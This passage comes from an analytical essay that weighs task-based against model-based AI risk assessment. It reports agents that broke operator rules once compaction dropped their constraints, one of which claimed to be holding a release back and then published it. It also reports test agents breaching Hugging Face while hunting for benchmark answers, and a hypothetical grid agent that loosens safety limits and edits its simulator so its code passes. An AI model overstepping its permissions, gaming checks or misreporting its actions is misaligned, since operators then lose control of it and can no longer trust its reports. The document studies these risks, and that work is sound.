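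An agent with a broad and lasting remit may take on new activities faster than any team can reassess it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests two ways to handle this. The agent could submit each of its plans for approval, so that people assess the plan instead of the agent. Or an organisation could treat the agent like an apprentice and extend its duties as evidence of good work builds up. The paper notes that the comparison is weak because nobody can punish an AI system or hold it answerable for what it does.

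A good record is also very weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. With write permission and no automatic check, the maintenance agent would still have about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without causing a blackout, and its operator would naturally conclude that the agent was safe. Near misses provide far more evidence. The same agent would schedule about two dangerous outages a year, which the operator could find by reviewing old schedule entries. Within five years, the operator would have about ten cases to study, most likely before the first blackout.

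## The argument for assessing tasks rather than models

In the grid example, one new permission made a blackout 50 times more likely, and no test of the model would have shown the change. The argument for assessing tasks generalises from cases like that. It has four premises:

1. Harm reaches the world through what people use a system to do.
2. One model carries different risks in different uses.
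3. An assessor can observe tasks and permissions, and can assign them to someone responsible.
4. People can change tasks and permissions without retraining the model.

All four hold for most ordinary uses of AI. Each also has exceptions, and these matter more for catastrophes than for everyday harm.

### Harm reaches the world through use

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor defend this premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, not development. A better model changes very little until somebody builds a product on it and other people change how they work, which takes a long time where mistakes have serious consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as whether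 someone will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that such bottlenecks delay AI's bad effects as well as its good ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that attackers don't have to wait for any of this. An attack is still a use of AI, so the premise still holds, but the assessor loses the years of warning that slow adoption would give.

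Harm during development is harder to fit into this argument. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while OpenAI was still evaluating the agents and before any customer had given them work. Two months later, in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that they had paid too little attention to risks in development and evaluation, and had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

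One reply is that an evaluation is a task too. The developer gives the system a job, tools and computers to run on, sometimes with fewer restrictions than a customer would accept. The premise therefore holds if "use" includes the developer's own use, and a complete task list has to include training runs and tests. But the developer must decide how much access is safe during a test before it has the results, so it would have to estimate what the model can do, probably from tests of earlier models.

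### One model, different risks

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) give the best-known statement of the second premise in their essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about an AI model's safety are meaningless without a specified context.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. The email may say only that a project has an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open the attached file. The harm is in the file, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails, which would also block legitimate uses such as marketing. Narayanan and Kapoor think the better defences are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a machine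 wrote the message.

They make the same argument about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise true news stories, and a propagandist could add the misleading context afterwards. They cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts on social media had 50 times the effect of false ones. They also argue that most questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about general biology. They claim that the dangerous information was already on the internet, but this was a judgement about the models of March 2024 and needs checking again for each new generation.

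Safety engineers reached a similar conclusion long before language models existed. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that works in a care home or a factory. In the care home it touches frail people who may move unexpectedly, so engineers must limit its force. In the factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

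Good results in one setting may also not predict results in another. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in Epic's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was partly predicting a diagnosis that someone had already made.

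Narayanan and Kapoor's claim is narrower than their essay's title suggests. The claim is mainly about misuse, and they think it applies less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful in every context. Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements for either side don't help.

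For catastrophic risk, the most important exception is a dangerous tendency that a model has in every use. Suppose a model is inclined to hide its mistakes from the people who supervise it. The harm would still depend on the context, since a hidden mistake would matter little in a news summary but could be grave in AI research. But the tendency is a single flaw with a single cause, and an assessor who examined each task separately could miss it in all of them.

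### Changing the setting but not the model

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, ran a series of experiments that bear directly on this premise. The researchers, from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, wanted to know why an AI agent breaks its operator's rules when the task is legitimate, nobody is attacking it and a permitted course of action remains open. They varied three factors:

- **Goal pressure:** the instructions add urgency, such as an approaching release deadline.
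- **Constraint degradation:** the agent can no longer see some of its rules.
- **Unsafe opportunity:** a tool that would break the rules becomes available partway through the task.

Constraint degradation can happen on long tasks because a model can work with only a limited amount of text at once. The software around the model therefore replaces older text with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary may record the goal and the progress so far but leave out what the operator prohibited. Those prohibitions still apply, but the agent no longer has access to them.

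The main experiment covered six tasks: sorting a mailbox, coordinating a calendar, recovering a missing research artifact, handling a software release, improving an evaluation and migrating a dataset. Five models (deepseek-v4-flash, glm-5.3-flash, gpt-5.6-luna, hy4-preview and minimax-m2.7) did each task five times under each of the eight combinations of the factors. That made 1,200 runs, all in a simulated environment.

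| Could the agent see its rules? | Was a forbidden action available? | Runs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 300 | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 300 | 9.33% |
| No | No | 300 | 0% |
| No | Yes | 300 | 55% |

The jump from 0 to 55 percent partly reflects how Ying and colleagues define loss of control. They count a run only if the agent carries out a forbidden action, so the rate had to be zero when no such action was available. The rise from 9.33 to 55 percent is more informative because it isolates the effect of hiding the rules. Goal pressure mattered much less, raising the rate from 49.3 to 60.7 percent when the rules were hidden and a forbidden action was available.

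The 9.33 percent also averages over tasks with very different results. The totals for each task and model imply that all 28 runs in which a model broke a rule it could see came from one of the six tasks, recovering the missing artifact. In that task, the operator had told the agent to use only the lab's own resources and to report the task as blocked if the documented checks failed. Deepseek-v4-flash and minimax-m2.7 each broke this rule in all ten runs, gpt-5.6-luna broke it in eight of ten, and the other two models never did. The models may have broken the rule in this task because obeying it meant admitting failure.

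The researchers then tried ten new tasks, including refunds, procurement and cloud recovery, with all three factors present. The agents lost control in 62 percent of 250 runs. The rate ranged from 20 percent for granting access rights to 100 percent for rolling back live software to an earlier version. The researchers did another 250 runs with the rules left visible and everything else the same, and the rate fell to zero.

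A last experiment tested whether compaction itself caused the loss of control. It used four of the ten tasks, all with high rates of loss of control. In 100 new runs with a summary that kept the rules, no agent broke them. In the 100 earlier runs on those tasks with a summary that left the rules out, agents broke them 87 percent of the time. The four studies included 1,800 runs in all.

The software rollback shows how the failure happens. The operator told the agent to prepare a rollback plan but not to carry it out, and to wait for the release owner if a check failed. After the check failed, the shortened summary described the objective as recovering the service and mentioned that "a direct rollback target is available", but left out the instruction not to carry out the plan. The agent changed the live system. When the summary included that instruction, the same model asked for approval.

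These percentages are not estimates of how often agents break rules in real use, because the researchers deliberately wrote summaries that left out the rules and did not measure how often ordinary compaction does so. It is also debatable whether an agent that acts on an incomplete summary has gone wrong or merely followed the only instructions it had. A smaller concern is that hy4-preview was both a test subject and a judge of the results. But the official verdicts came from fixed rules that checked the state of the simulated environment, and the judge's verdicts matched them in 94.5 percent of the main experiment's runs and in all later runs.

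The experiments support the second premise, since the same five models were harmless or unruly depending on what they could see and do. But the experiments also show that the model matters. In the ten new tasks, with the same tools and the same rules missing, hy4-preview lost control in 30 percent of runs and minimax-m2.7 in 92 percent. In a content-moderation task, hy4-preview stopped to ask whether it should suspend five accounts, while deepseek-v4-flash suspended them.

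### How far this is from a catastrophe

Ying and colleagues count a loss of control when an agent takes an action that its operator has not authorised, the action changes something outside the agent, and nothing blocks the change. Intentions and failed attempts don't count. This makes the result easy to check, but the threshold is so low that deleting three emails counted as a loss of control in one run.

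Most other definitions concern what people can still do afterwards. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), loss of control means that a human operator can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which deals with AI that developers use internally, applies the term when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt the changes AI makes. None of the 1,800 runs came close to meeting either definition. Each simulation ended when the task did or when it reached its turn limit, and the researchers could have stopped it at any time.

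The warning scale in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* gives some idea of how far a single simulated study is from large-scale harm. Such a study falls below level 2, which requires isolated incidents in real use or several research findings that point the same way. Level 4 involves widespread incidents and measurable harm. Corrective measures stop working and harm occurs at scale only at level 5, the top of the scale.

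The mechanism could still contribute to something much worse. The grid's maintenance agent might lose the rule "propose dates only" in the same way, and if it had write access, a power line could go out of service in a cold week. To get from that outage to millions of deaths, an assessor would have to assume far higher stakes, many simultaneous failures and people who could not intervene in time. The experiments provide no evidence about any of these.

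### Who can observe a task, and who can change it

The third premise is most plausible for an organisation that knows what it wants from an AI system. The electricity operator can list the agent's five tasks, read its permissions from a settings page and name the manager who approved them, without having to determine what the model is really capable of.

Narayanan and Kapoor raise a good objection to their own argument. If safety were a property of models, they note, it would be fairly clear that developers were liable when their guarantees failed. Once safety depends on context, responsibility becomes "extremely messy". A phishing email may involve the model's developer, a company that hosts the model, an email provider and a criminal, and only the criminal knows what the task is. People who plan an attack also have a strong reason to split it into innocent-looking requests.

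A task can become visible over time. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company hosting a model can judge an account's history of hundreds of queries far more easily than a single query, and can sometimes use the attack itself as evidence of intent. This works only if somebody keeps the records, and it may come too late if the first attack is the catastrophe. The premise therefore holds fairly well for organisations that cooperate, but badly for people who hide what they are doing.

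Even with a cooperative user, an agent may not be acting on its written permissions. In the Tencent experiments, the operator's policy never changed, but the agents stopped seeing it, and their status messages didn't show this. One agent reported that it was holding back a software release, then published it on the next turn. An assessor who read only the policy and the agent's messages would have missed the problem.

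The same experiments strongly support the fourth premise. Keeping the original rules in view eliminated every violation in the ten new tasks, and taking away the forbidden tool did the same in the six tasks of the main experiment. Neither change required retraining the models. In the artifact task, three models ignored a rule they could read, which suggests that taking away the tool is safer because it doesn't rely on the model to obey.

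But permissions are as easy to loosen as to tighten, and some models are beyond anyone's control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters), anyone with suitable computers can run it for any purpose, with any tools, and no deployer or developer can withdraw a permission from all the copies. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that open-weight models, together with widespread paid access to the best closed ones, put publicly available capabilities at most a few months behind the frontier. They conclude that governments should invest in resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand attacks, and should not try to keep capabilities secret. They may well be right, but they abandon the fourth premise for open models, because better defences against phishing or disease reduce the harm from a task without changing the task.

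### The case for testing capabilities

Developers have reason to test the model first, because they can't foresee what people will use it for. McDermid and colleagues describe the frameworks that two companies had published by January 2025. Google DeepMind set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research. These are thresholds at which a model may pose heightened risk without further safeguards. OpenAI's categories were cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Both companies' categories are abilities that could make many different tasks dangerous, rather than tasks that a customer assigns.

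The case for testing the model itself is strongest when the model fails the test. If a model can't help design a pathogen even when skilled testers push it as hard as they can, it can't do so in any task, including tasks that nobody has thought of. McDermid and colleagues call this the argument from inability, which holds that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting. One good negative result can replace an endless list of tasks, and it remains useful after the weights become public. But the result depends on how hard the testers tried and what tools they gave the model. *Agents of Chaos*, a study of agents built with the open-source framework OpenClaw, warns that connecting a model to tools and memory creates new ways to fail, even when the model performs well on isolated tasks.

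A positive result is much less informative. It shows that some use of the model could be dangerous, but not which use, how likely it is or who would be hurt. McDermid and colleagues argue that nobody can judge the benefit or risk of an ability such as autonomy without knowing what it is used for. The same autonomy might be used to produce pictures of cats or to search for signs of cancer. As models improve and pass more of these tests, developers are less able to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, and they need to know more about the context in which it is used.

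Engineers have tried to assess components before knowing how they will be used, with mixed results. The car-safety standard ISO 26262 allows this for what it calls a "safety element out of context". One author advised on such a case, a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit to each wheel, to the axle or only at the back. Covering every possible arrangement was more complex than analysing one actual car, and a general AI model has far more possible arrangements than a motor.

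Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, criticises many policy proposals for failing to address the technical and strategic realities of creating powerful AI safely. This criticism applies to task-by-task assessment if the assessment starts only when there is a product to deploy.

A more radical proposal would drop tasks from the analysis. *A Systematic Approach to AI Risk Analysis Through Cognitive Capabilities*, a LessWrong post, divides every task into knowledge, physical capabilities and cognitive capabilities. The post argues that knowledge is inert until someone processes or acts on it, and that physical capabilities are fairly easy to monitor. It therefore focuses on cognitive capabilities, which almost any dangerous action requires. The proposed method is to list risks and 15 to 50 cognitive capabilities, then work out which risks each combination of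 capabilities could enable. Developers could then watch for dangerous combinations before a model can carry out a dangerous task.

An assessor who begins with a familiar disaster tends to find the route she expected, so starting from capabilities has an advantage. But 15 capabilities have 32,767 possible combinations, and 50 have about $10^{15}$, so assessors would need a way to choose among them. The assumption about knowledge is also doubtful, because a model can provide the missing facts to a person who does the thinking. The author spent only 30 to 60 minutes on the post and invited criticism, so it is best to treat it as a research idea.

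### Replacing model assessments or adding to them

The four premises show that testing the model alone can't establish how risky a deployment is, but they don't show that a list of tasks can establish this without a test of the model. In the Tencent experiments, the rate of loss of control varied enormously with both the task and the model, so an assessor who knew only one of them would have made large errors.

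The argument for replacing model assessments works only if all four premises hold without exception. They come closest to holding when a known organisation gives a hosted model defined work with limited tools. In that case, the task should largely determine what the system may do, with a capability score as one input. The premises are weakest for publicly available weights, users who hide their purpose and tests inside AI companies. In those cases, the model's capabilities and propensities may be most of what anyone can examine in advance.

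Even Narayanan and Kapoor would keep testing models, but they want testers to concentrate on early warning, by finding out what attackers could soon do with the best available AI, and they want third parties to lead the work. Developers have little incentive to look for uses they can't prevent, because if they found one, they would have to admit that they were releasing the model anyway. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists evaluations of systems, assessments of their safety and assessments of their downstream impact as separate subjects.

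Assessment by task therefore supplements capability tests, which come first because they indicate which tasks could be dangerous. The developer can then use the task assessment to decide which tools and permissions to withhold. A developer that intends to publish the weights must decide whether to release them once the capability tests are done, because it cannot recall them if a later assessment finds a danger.

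## The objection that AI agents act outside their tasks

The estimate of one blackout in 5,000 years for the read-only maintenance agent covered the ways its assigned work could go wrong, but not the chance that the agent would do something else. The objection is that an assigned task limits the risk only if the system stays within the task, and a capable agent may not.

If $d$ is the probability that an agent leaves its task in a given year, the expected harm for that year is

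$$(1-d)\,h_{\text{in}} + d\,h_{\text{out}}$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the expected harm if the agent keeps to the task and $h_{\text{out}}$ the expected harm if it doesn't. Assessment by task estimates $h_{\text{in}}$. Suppose the maintenance agent left its task in one year out of a thousand, and half of those years ended in a blackout. Departures would then add 0.0005 blackouts a year to the 0.0002 already counted, so the omitted part of the risk would be more than twice as large as the part on the list. The one in a thousand is invented, and an operator would have very little to base a real figure on.

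Some agents in the Tencent experiments broke rules they could read, so only enforced permissions reduce the harm when an agent acts outside its task. A stronger version of the objection is that no system could finish the most valuable tasks by following approved steps.

### Tasks that people can describe only by their results

Barnett and Gillen (2024) make the harsher version of the objection in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes*. They consider scientific work on the scale of the Manhattan Project or a cure for cancer. They call a task "hard" if it involves new problems and a wide range of skills, if only a tiny share of the possible courses of action succeed, and if people can specify it only by its outcome. For example, telling someone to bake a cake without giving them a recipe specifies the outcome but not the actions.

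Nobody can write down the steps that lead to a cure for cancer, so a developer can only describe what would count as a cure. The obstacles are also unknown, and preparing a response to every possible one in advance would take far too much computation. A system that succeeds must therefore work out its responses as it goes, and the good responses have only one thing in common, which is that they lead to the result. Barnett and Gillen conclude that such a system will be "approximately consequentialist", meaning that its behaviour is well described as choosing actions to bring about an outcome. They define a purely consequentialist goal as one whose achievement depends only on the final state of the world, whatever actions led there. This is a problem for anyone who relies on a list of tasks and permissions, because such a list mostly describes approved ways of reaching a result.

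Barnett and Gillen don't rule out that some of the constraints developers add will work, but they expect simple ones to fail under pressure. A system that must not say anything false can still mislead people by choosing which facts to report. A system that must not affect the world outside its laboratory may have learned only to keep physical substances inside, so it could still send radio signals to computers elsewhere.

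The system must also learn during the project. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to invent Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do difficult calculations. A person could decide what an AI system is allowed to learn, but they would have to understand the problem at least as well as the system does, and the work would slow to human speed. An assessor who approves such a project at the start is therefore approving a system whose abilities will change before the project ends.

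None of this would matter much if the system pursued the outcome its developers intended. Barnett and Gillen argue that training can't ensure this, because developers reward behaviour, and many goals produce the same behaviour. In their example, developers train a system to solve puzzles and penalise it for tampering with the program that checks its solutions. The trained system might avoid tampering on principle, or only because it falsely believes that tampering doesn't work. In the second case, it may start to tamper once it learns that tampering can work.

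The conclusion depends on every step of this argument, and Barnett and Gillen say their report probably contains mistakes that could change the conclusion dramatically. The argument that hard tasks require flexible pursuit of an outcome seems fairly strong. The claim that training will usually produce the wrong outcome is more doubtful, since knowing the range of goals that fit some behaviour isn't enough to predict which one training will produce. Barnett and Gillen also wrote that the AI systems of 2024 did not seem dangerously capable or goal-directed.

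But their reasoning starts with the task, so an assessor can use their features of a hard task to filter a task list. Proposing dates for line repairs has few of these features, because the operator can describe the steps and most of the obstacles are familiar. "Grow this business" has most of them, so the assessor shouldn't treat the wording of that assignment as a limit on what the system will do.

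### A theorem about objectives that score only outcomes

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise part of this worry in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, a designer can't fully state their preferences over outcomes, so the agent maximises a simplified objective that scores only outcomes. Developers can instead score the actions themselves, as they do when they train a system to imitate people.

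Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two agents that are ignorant of the designer's wishes. The first also knows nothing about the world, like a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. Its best average result is $V_0$. The second knows the world perfectly but pursues an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes. Its best average result is $\overline{V}$, with standard deviation $\overline{\sigma}$. In the cases that concern them, $\overline{V}$ is close to zero and far below $V_0$. A catastrophe is any result below a threshold $V^\dagger$ set between the two, so the standard is relative and doesn't depend on a count of deaths.

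Their main theorem gives the least information about the designer's true preferences $r^*$ that the simplified objective $\hat r$ must contain if the agent is to stay above the threshold:

$$I(r^*;\hat r)\;\ge\;\frac{1}{\sup_{o}\,p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\overline V+\overline\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left side is a number of bits. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the average chance that a capable agent could bring about outcome $o$ if it tried, and "sup" picks out the easiest outcome to bring about. The term $d_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the threshold is from the result of pursuing an unrelated objective. The reasoning is that describing one acceptable outcome isn't enough, because the agent may be unable to reach it. The designer needs a long list of alternatives, and the list grows as each outcome becomes harder to reach.

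For a software agent, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer might need millions or billions of such outcomes. But the amount of information required depends heavily on the values assumed. If the threshold were 0.5, $\overline V+\overline\sigma/2$ were 0.001 and the easiest outcome had a one-in-a-billion chance, the formula would give about four billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could plausibly supply. The requirement becomes impossible to meet in practice only if outcomes are much harder to reach, or if pursuing an unrelated objective is worth vastly less than 0.001.

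The theorem has several conditions:

- The designer fixes the objective before the agent learns about the world.
- The agent knows the world and finds the best possible plan for the objective.
- How good an outcome is has no connection with how easy it is to reach.
- The value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other.

The last condition is unrealistic, since anyone who knows that one blackout is bad can guess that a similar one is bad too. A second theorem replaces it with the weaker assumption that the agent generalises perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. The requirement stays about as large if each of the agent's choices leads with certainty to one outcome and similar outcomes are equally easy to reach.

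Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with an agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Its objective rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit, so the agent loosens the limits, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes. The risk comes from the agent's competence, since a random agent would struggle to write a change that anyone accepted.

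A list of tasks might not reveal that the agent had acted outside its task here, because editing the grid's software is its job. An assessor who asked what each permission allowed the agent to do could still reduce the danger by letting it edit the control software but not the simulator that tests that software.

Weakening the agent is the remedy the mathematics supports. A third theorem shows that, under a mild condition, even a very small amount of information about the designer's wishes can be enough to beat $V_0$, provided the agent doesn't optimise too hard. This proves that a suitable combination of objective and optimisation pressure exists, but it doesn't provide a way to find it. Marklund and colleagues also suggest updating the objective while the agent works, but their theorems don't cover this.

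The results don't directly apply to most AI systems in use. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy the model with its parameters frozen, so it isn't explicitly maximising anything. Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when frozen systems are safe to future work. The theorem is therefore a warning about what very capable optimisers would do, and it can't give a value of $d$ for any current agent.

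### Could advanced AI remain a set of bounded services?

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that powerful AI need not take the form of a single agent pursuing an open-ended goal. If it did, task lists would be of little use. In AI research and development, people choose a problem, write an objective and train a system to do the work. As AI takes over more of this process, it can produce new services faster, including services that develop other services. Together, these services could then do any task, without any one of them being able to do every task.

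Drexler also disputes that making a system better at its task gives it broader goals. He argues that strong optimisation for a bounded task concentrates a system's abilities on that task, and that seeking more resources or avoiding shutdown would usually interfere with it. Language translation, for example, may require very broad knowledge of the world, but a system optimised for it still produces only translations. He also thinks competition would not force people to hand strategic decisions to AI systems, because speed matters less in strategic decisions than in tactical ones and people can evaluate the advice they get.

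The AI services Drexler describes would suit task-by-task assessment very well, because each system would have a defined task, limited resources and known channels to other systems. He still expects accidents, abuse and economic disruption sooner than people think, and he notes that organisations using these services might themselves pursue power and resources.

Richard Ngo replied to Drexler in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), arguing that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Many tasks don't split cleanly, and Ngo used writing his reply as an example. He had to constantly revise his overall impression of Drexler's ideas as he wrote, and he couldn't see how separate services would share that work. Someone would also have to coordinate the services. If an AI system did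 this, it would need long-range plans and a broad understanding of the world, and it could use the services for whatever goal it had.

Ngo also expects companies to remove people from the process for the sake of efficiency. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, or on another system's way of carrying it out, the company has little reason to keep the chief executive. It may then give the combined system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Ngo was sympathetic to the idea that AI services would replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before any single superhuman system existed.

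Rohin Shah made a more technical objection in his summary of Drexler's report on LessWrong. In computer vision and language processing, systems trained as a whole had overtaken systems that engineers assembled from parts. He expected services to come first because structured approaches need less computation, but he thought unified agents would do better at most tasks once they could be built. Drexler's separation between training and use didn't reassure him either, since a trained system with access to external memory might still plan while in use.

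Wei Dai, commenting on the same post, gave an example that is relevant to every list of bounded tasks. Suppose someone asks a planning service for a plan to cure cancer. The service counts as bounded because it has limited time and delivers one document, but the plan could still include the extinction of humanity. Shah answered that the danger would then lie in the plan and not in the service, which should make it easier to find and fix, but he admitted that he couldn't really explain why. His answer also depends on someone checking the plan, and Dai was imagining a user who had removed that step to save time.

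The essayist Gwern Branwen reached a similar conclusion in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, although he was answering an earlier proposal to limit AI to giving advice. His economic argument uses Amdahl's law. If a human reviewer accounts for a share $f$ of the time each decision takes, speeding up everything else can make the process at most $1/f$ times as fast. If the reviewer takes half the time, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed. The incentive to remove the reviewer therefore grows as the AI improves. Gwern also argues that agents learn better because they can choose which data to study, how long to compute and which outside tools to use. An agent can always decline to act, so in principle it should do at least as well as a tool. This argument concerns performance, and it assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. Gwern accepts that regulation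 and fear of rare disasters could slow the shift to agents.

The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. In a follow-up four years after his report, Drexler wrote that he had meant to add to concerns about agents, not dismiss them. He said that a world of AI services might also produce dangerous agents without much difficulty, and that people might be unable to prevent it. For an assessor, bounded services are therefore a design that organisations can choose but may abandon under competition. The electricity manager who dropped the engineer's copying step was responding to the pressure that Ngo and Gwern describe.

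### What happened in 2026

This dispute was mostly about the future until the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, provided a real case. OpenAI had assigned its agents ExploitGym, a test of cybersecurity skills with a definite score. The task was narrow and bounded, much closer to a Drexler service than to "cure cancer".

Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it and reported it to law enforcement. Five days later, OpenAI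 identified its own models as the source.

The agents don't seem to have set out to do damage. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, and that OpenAI had denied the models had any malicious intent. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious while it mapped out what it could do. The agents were therefore still trying to pass the test when they attacked an organisation that had nothing to do with it.

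The agents did real but limited harm. They gained administrator control over parts of Hugging Face's internal systems, including the ability to change private source code, according to DeepLearning.AI's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced its credentials, and it found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents also got into the environments of other organisations.

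How an assessor classifies the attack depends on OpenAI's instructions. If OpenAI in effect told the agent to "get the best score you can", breaking into another company could count as a terrible side effect of doing the task. If the instruction was to "solve these problems in this environment", the break-in was a departure from the task. Hugging Face suffered the same damage in either case, so distinguishing among routes to catastrophe is of little help to it.

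The attack is good evidence that capable agents can take serious unauthorised actions while working on a bounded task. It is much weaker evidence about how often this happens, since a single case doesn't show how many comparable tests ended without trouble. The task was also unusual, because agents in a cybersecurity test are told to find and exploit weaknesses, so one that goes too far is likely to do so by hacking. An agent that books repair crews has less reason to look for weaknesses, though the same underlying model might be able to find them.

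The attack took place during testing, so even a complete list of the tasks customers give OpenAI's products would not have included the ExploitGym run. Hugging Face couldn't have found the danger by listing its own uses of AI either, because the agents belonged to someone else.

### Assessing what a system can reach

If training and testing counted as tasks, the ExploitGym run would have been on the list of tasks to assess, but listing it would not have been enough. An assessor who looked only at the assigned work would have seen a system solving problems in an environment that OpenAI considered secure, and would have expected the run to produce a score and almost no harm.

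A better reply is to assess every action the system could take from where it is, whether or not anyone has asked for it. The Playbook already does some of this by telling deployers to work out everything that an affordance makes possible. For a test, assessors would list each connection and tool the agents have, assume that the outer barrier fails, and work out what the agents could do next. In the Hugging Face case, they would have found that the agents could attack any organisation with systems on the internet. Reaching that alarming conclusion requires no prediction of what the agents would try to do.

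The list can still be wrong, because it depends on what people know about their own barriers. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) attributes the breakout to a previously unknown vulnerability, so nobody could have included it in a list of reachable actions. An assessor can assume that some unknown flaw exists, but then has to judge whether this particular model is good enough to find it, which makes the assessment by task partly an assessment of the model.

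Tests of that ability are hard to interpret. Barnett and Gillen consider training a model to find planted flaws in computer code, to see whether it has the skill. The model might do well because the training taught it the skill, or do badly because the training failed to bring out a skill it already had. The test also wouldn't show whether the model can plan an escape.

Ranking tasks only by the actions a system could reach also works poorly. Once the assessor assumes that barriers fail, a news summariser and a research agent with the same model and internet connection can reach the same disasters. Every task with an internet connection then looks catastrophic, and the assessor can't distinguish between them. To do so, she has to estimate how likely each system is to depart from each task. Both the task and the model mattered in the Tencent experiments, so she has to test the two together.

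The reply therefore supports only a more modest form of task-by-task assessment. An assessor can't treat the risk of the assigned work as an upper limit on the risk of the system, but she can use the task to decide which connections the system needs. Each connection she removes reduces the number of actions the system can take. This works well for the maintenance agent, which can do its job with a few records and a text editor, but badly for a system meant to do years of original research, because nobody can say in advance what that system will need.

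Testing falls in between. A developer can start a new model with no outside connection and add access in stages, although a test with fewer tools will reveal less about what the model can do. The developer can also stop and draw up the list again when the model behaves unexpectedly. OpenAI had two chances to do this before the attack on Hugging Face. In May, agents used an internal software repository in unexpected ways to communicate with one another, and in early July agents compromised the same repository and caused an outage.

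## Adding up tasks, and risks that no single task contains

An assessor who has estimated the risk of every task, including the chance that a system leaves it, still has to combine the estimates. Suppose the tasks are independent of one another, and task $i$ has probability $p_i$ of causing serious harm in a given year. The chance that at least one of $n$ tasks does so is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

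The product is the chance that every task goes well. With 10,000 tasks at one in a million each, the formula gives $1-0.999999^{10{,}000}\approx 0.00995$, or about 1 percent. When the probabilities are this small, adding them gives nearly the same answer. The steps of a single project, such as a biological attack, combine differently because all of them have to succeed.

The formula is accurate only to the extent that risks are independent across tasks, which is a strong assumption for AI because a single model may do thousands of different tasks.

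### One flaw in 10,000 tasks

Suppose one model does all 10,000 tasks, and the only danger is a single flaw in it. A rare event, such as a faulty update, has a one-in-a-million chance of triggering that flaw in a year. Each task is as risky as before, but the chance that anything goes wrong falls from 1 percent to one in a million. If the flaw is triggered, all 10,000 tasks fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

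The expected number of failures is 0.01 a year in both cases. If each failure did the same harm regardless of the others, the expected harm would be the same too. But in a catastrophe, harm often grows faster than the number of failures. An electricity operator that loses power can borrow crews and generators from its neighbours, but if every operator loses power in the same week, nobody has any to lend.

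Suppose a catastrophe requires at least ten failures in the same year. The table also includes an intermediate case, in which 1% of each task's risk comes from a shared flaw and the rest is independent.

| | No shared flaw | 1% of the risk from a shared flaw | All of the risk from a shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
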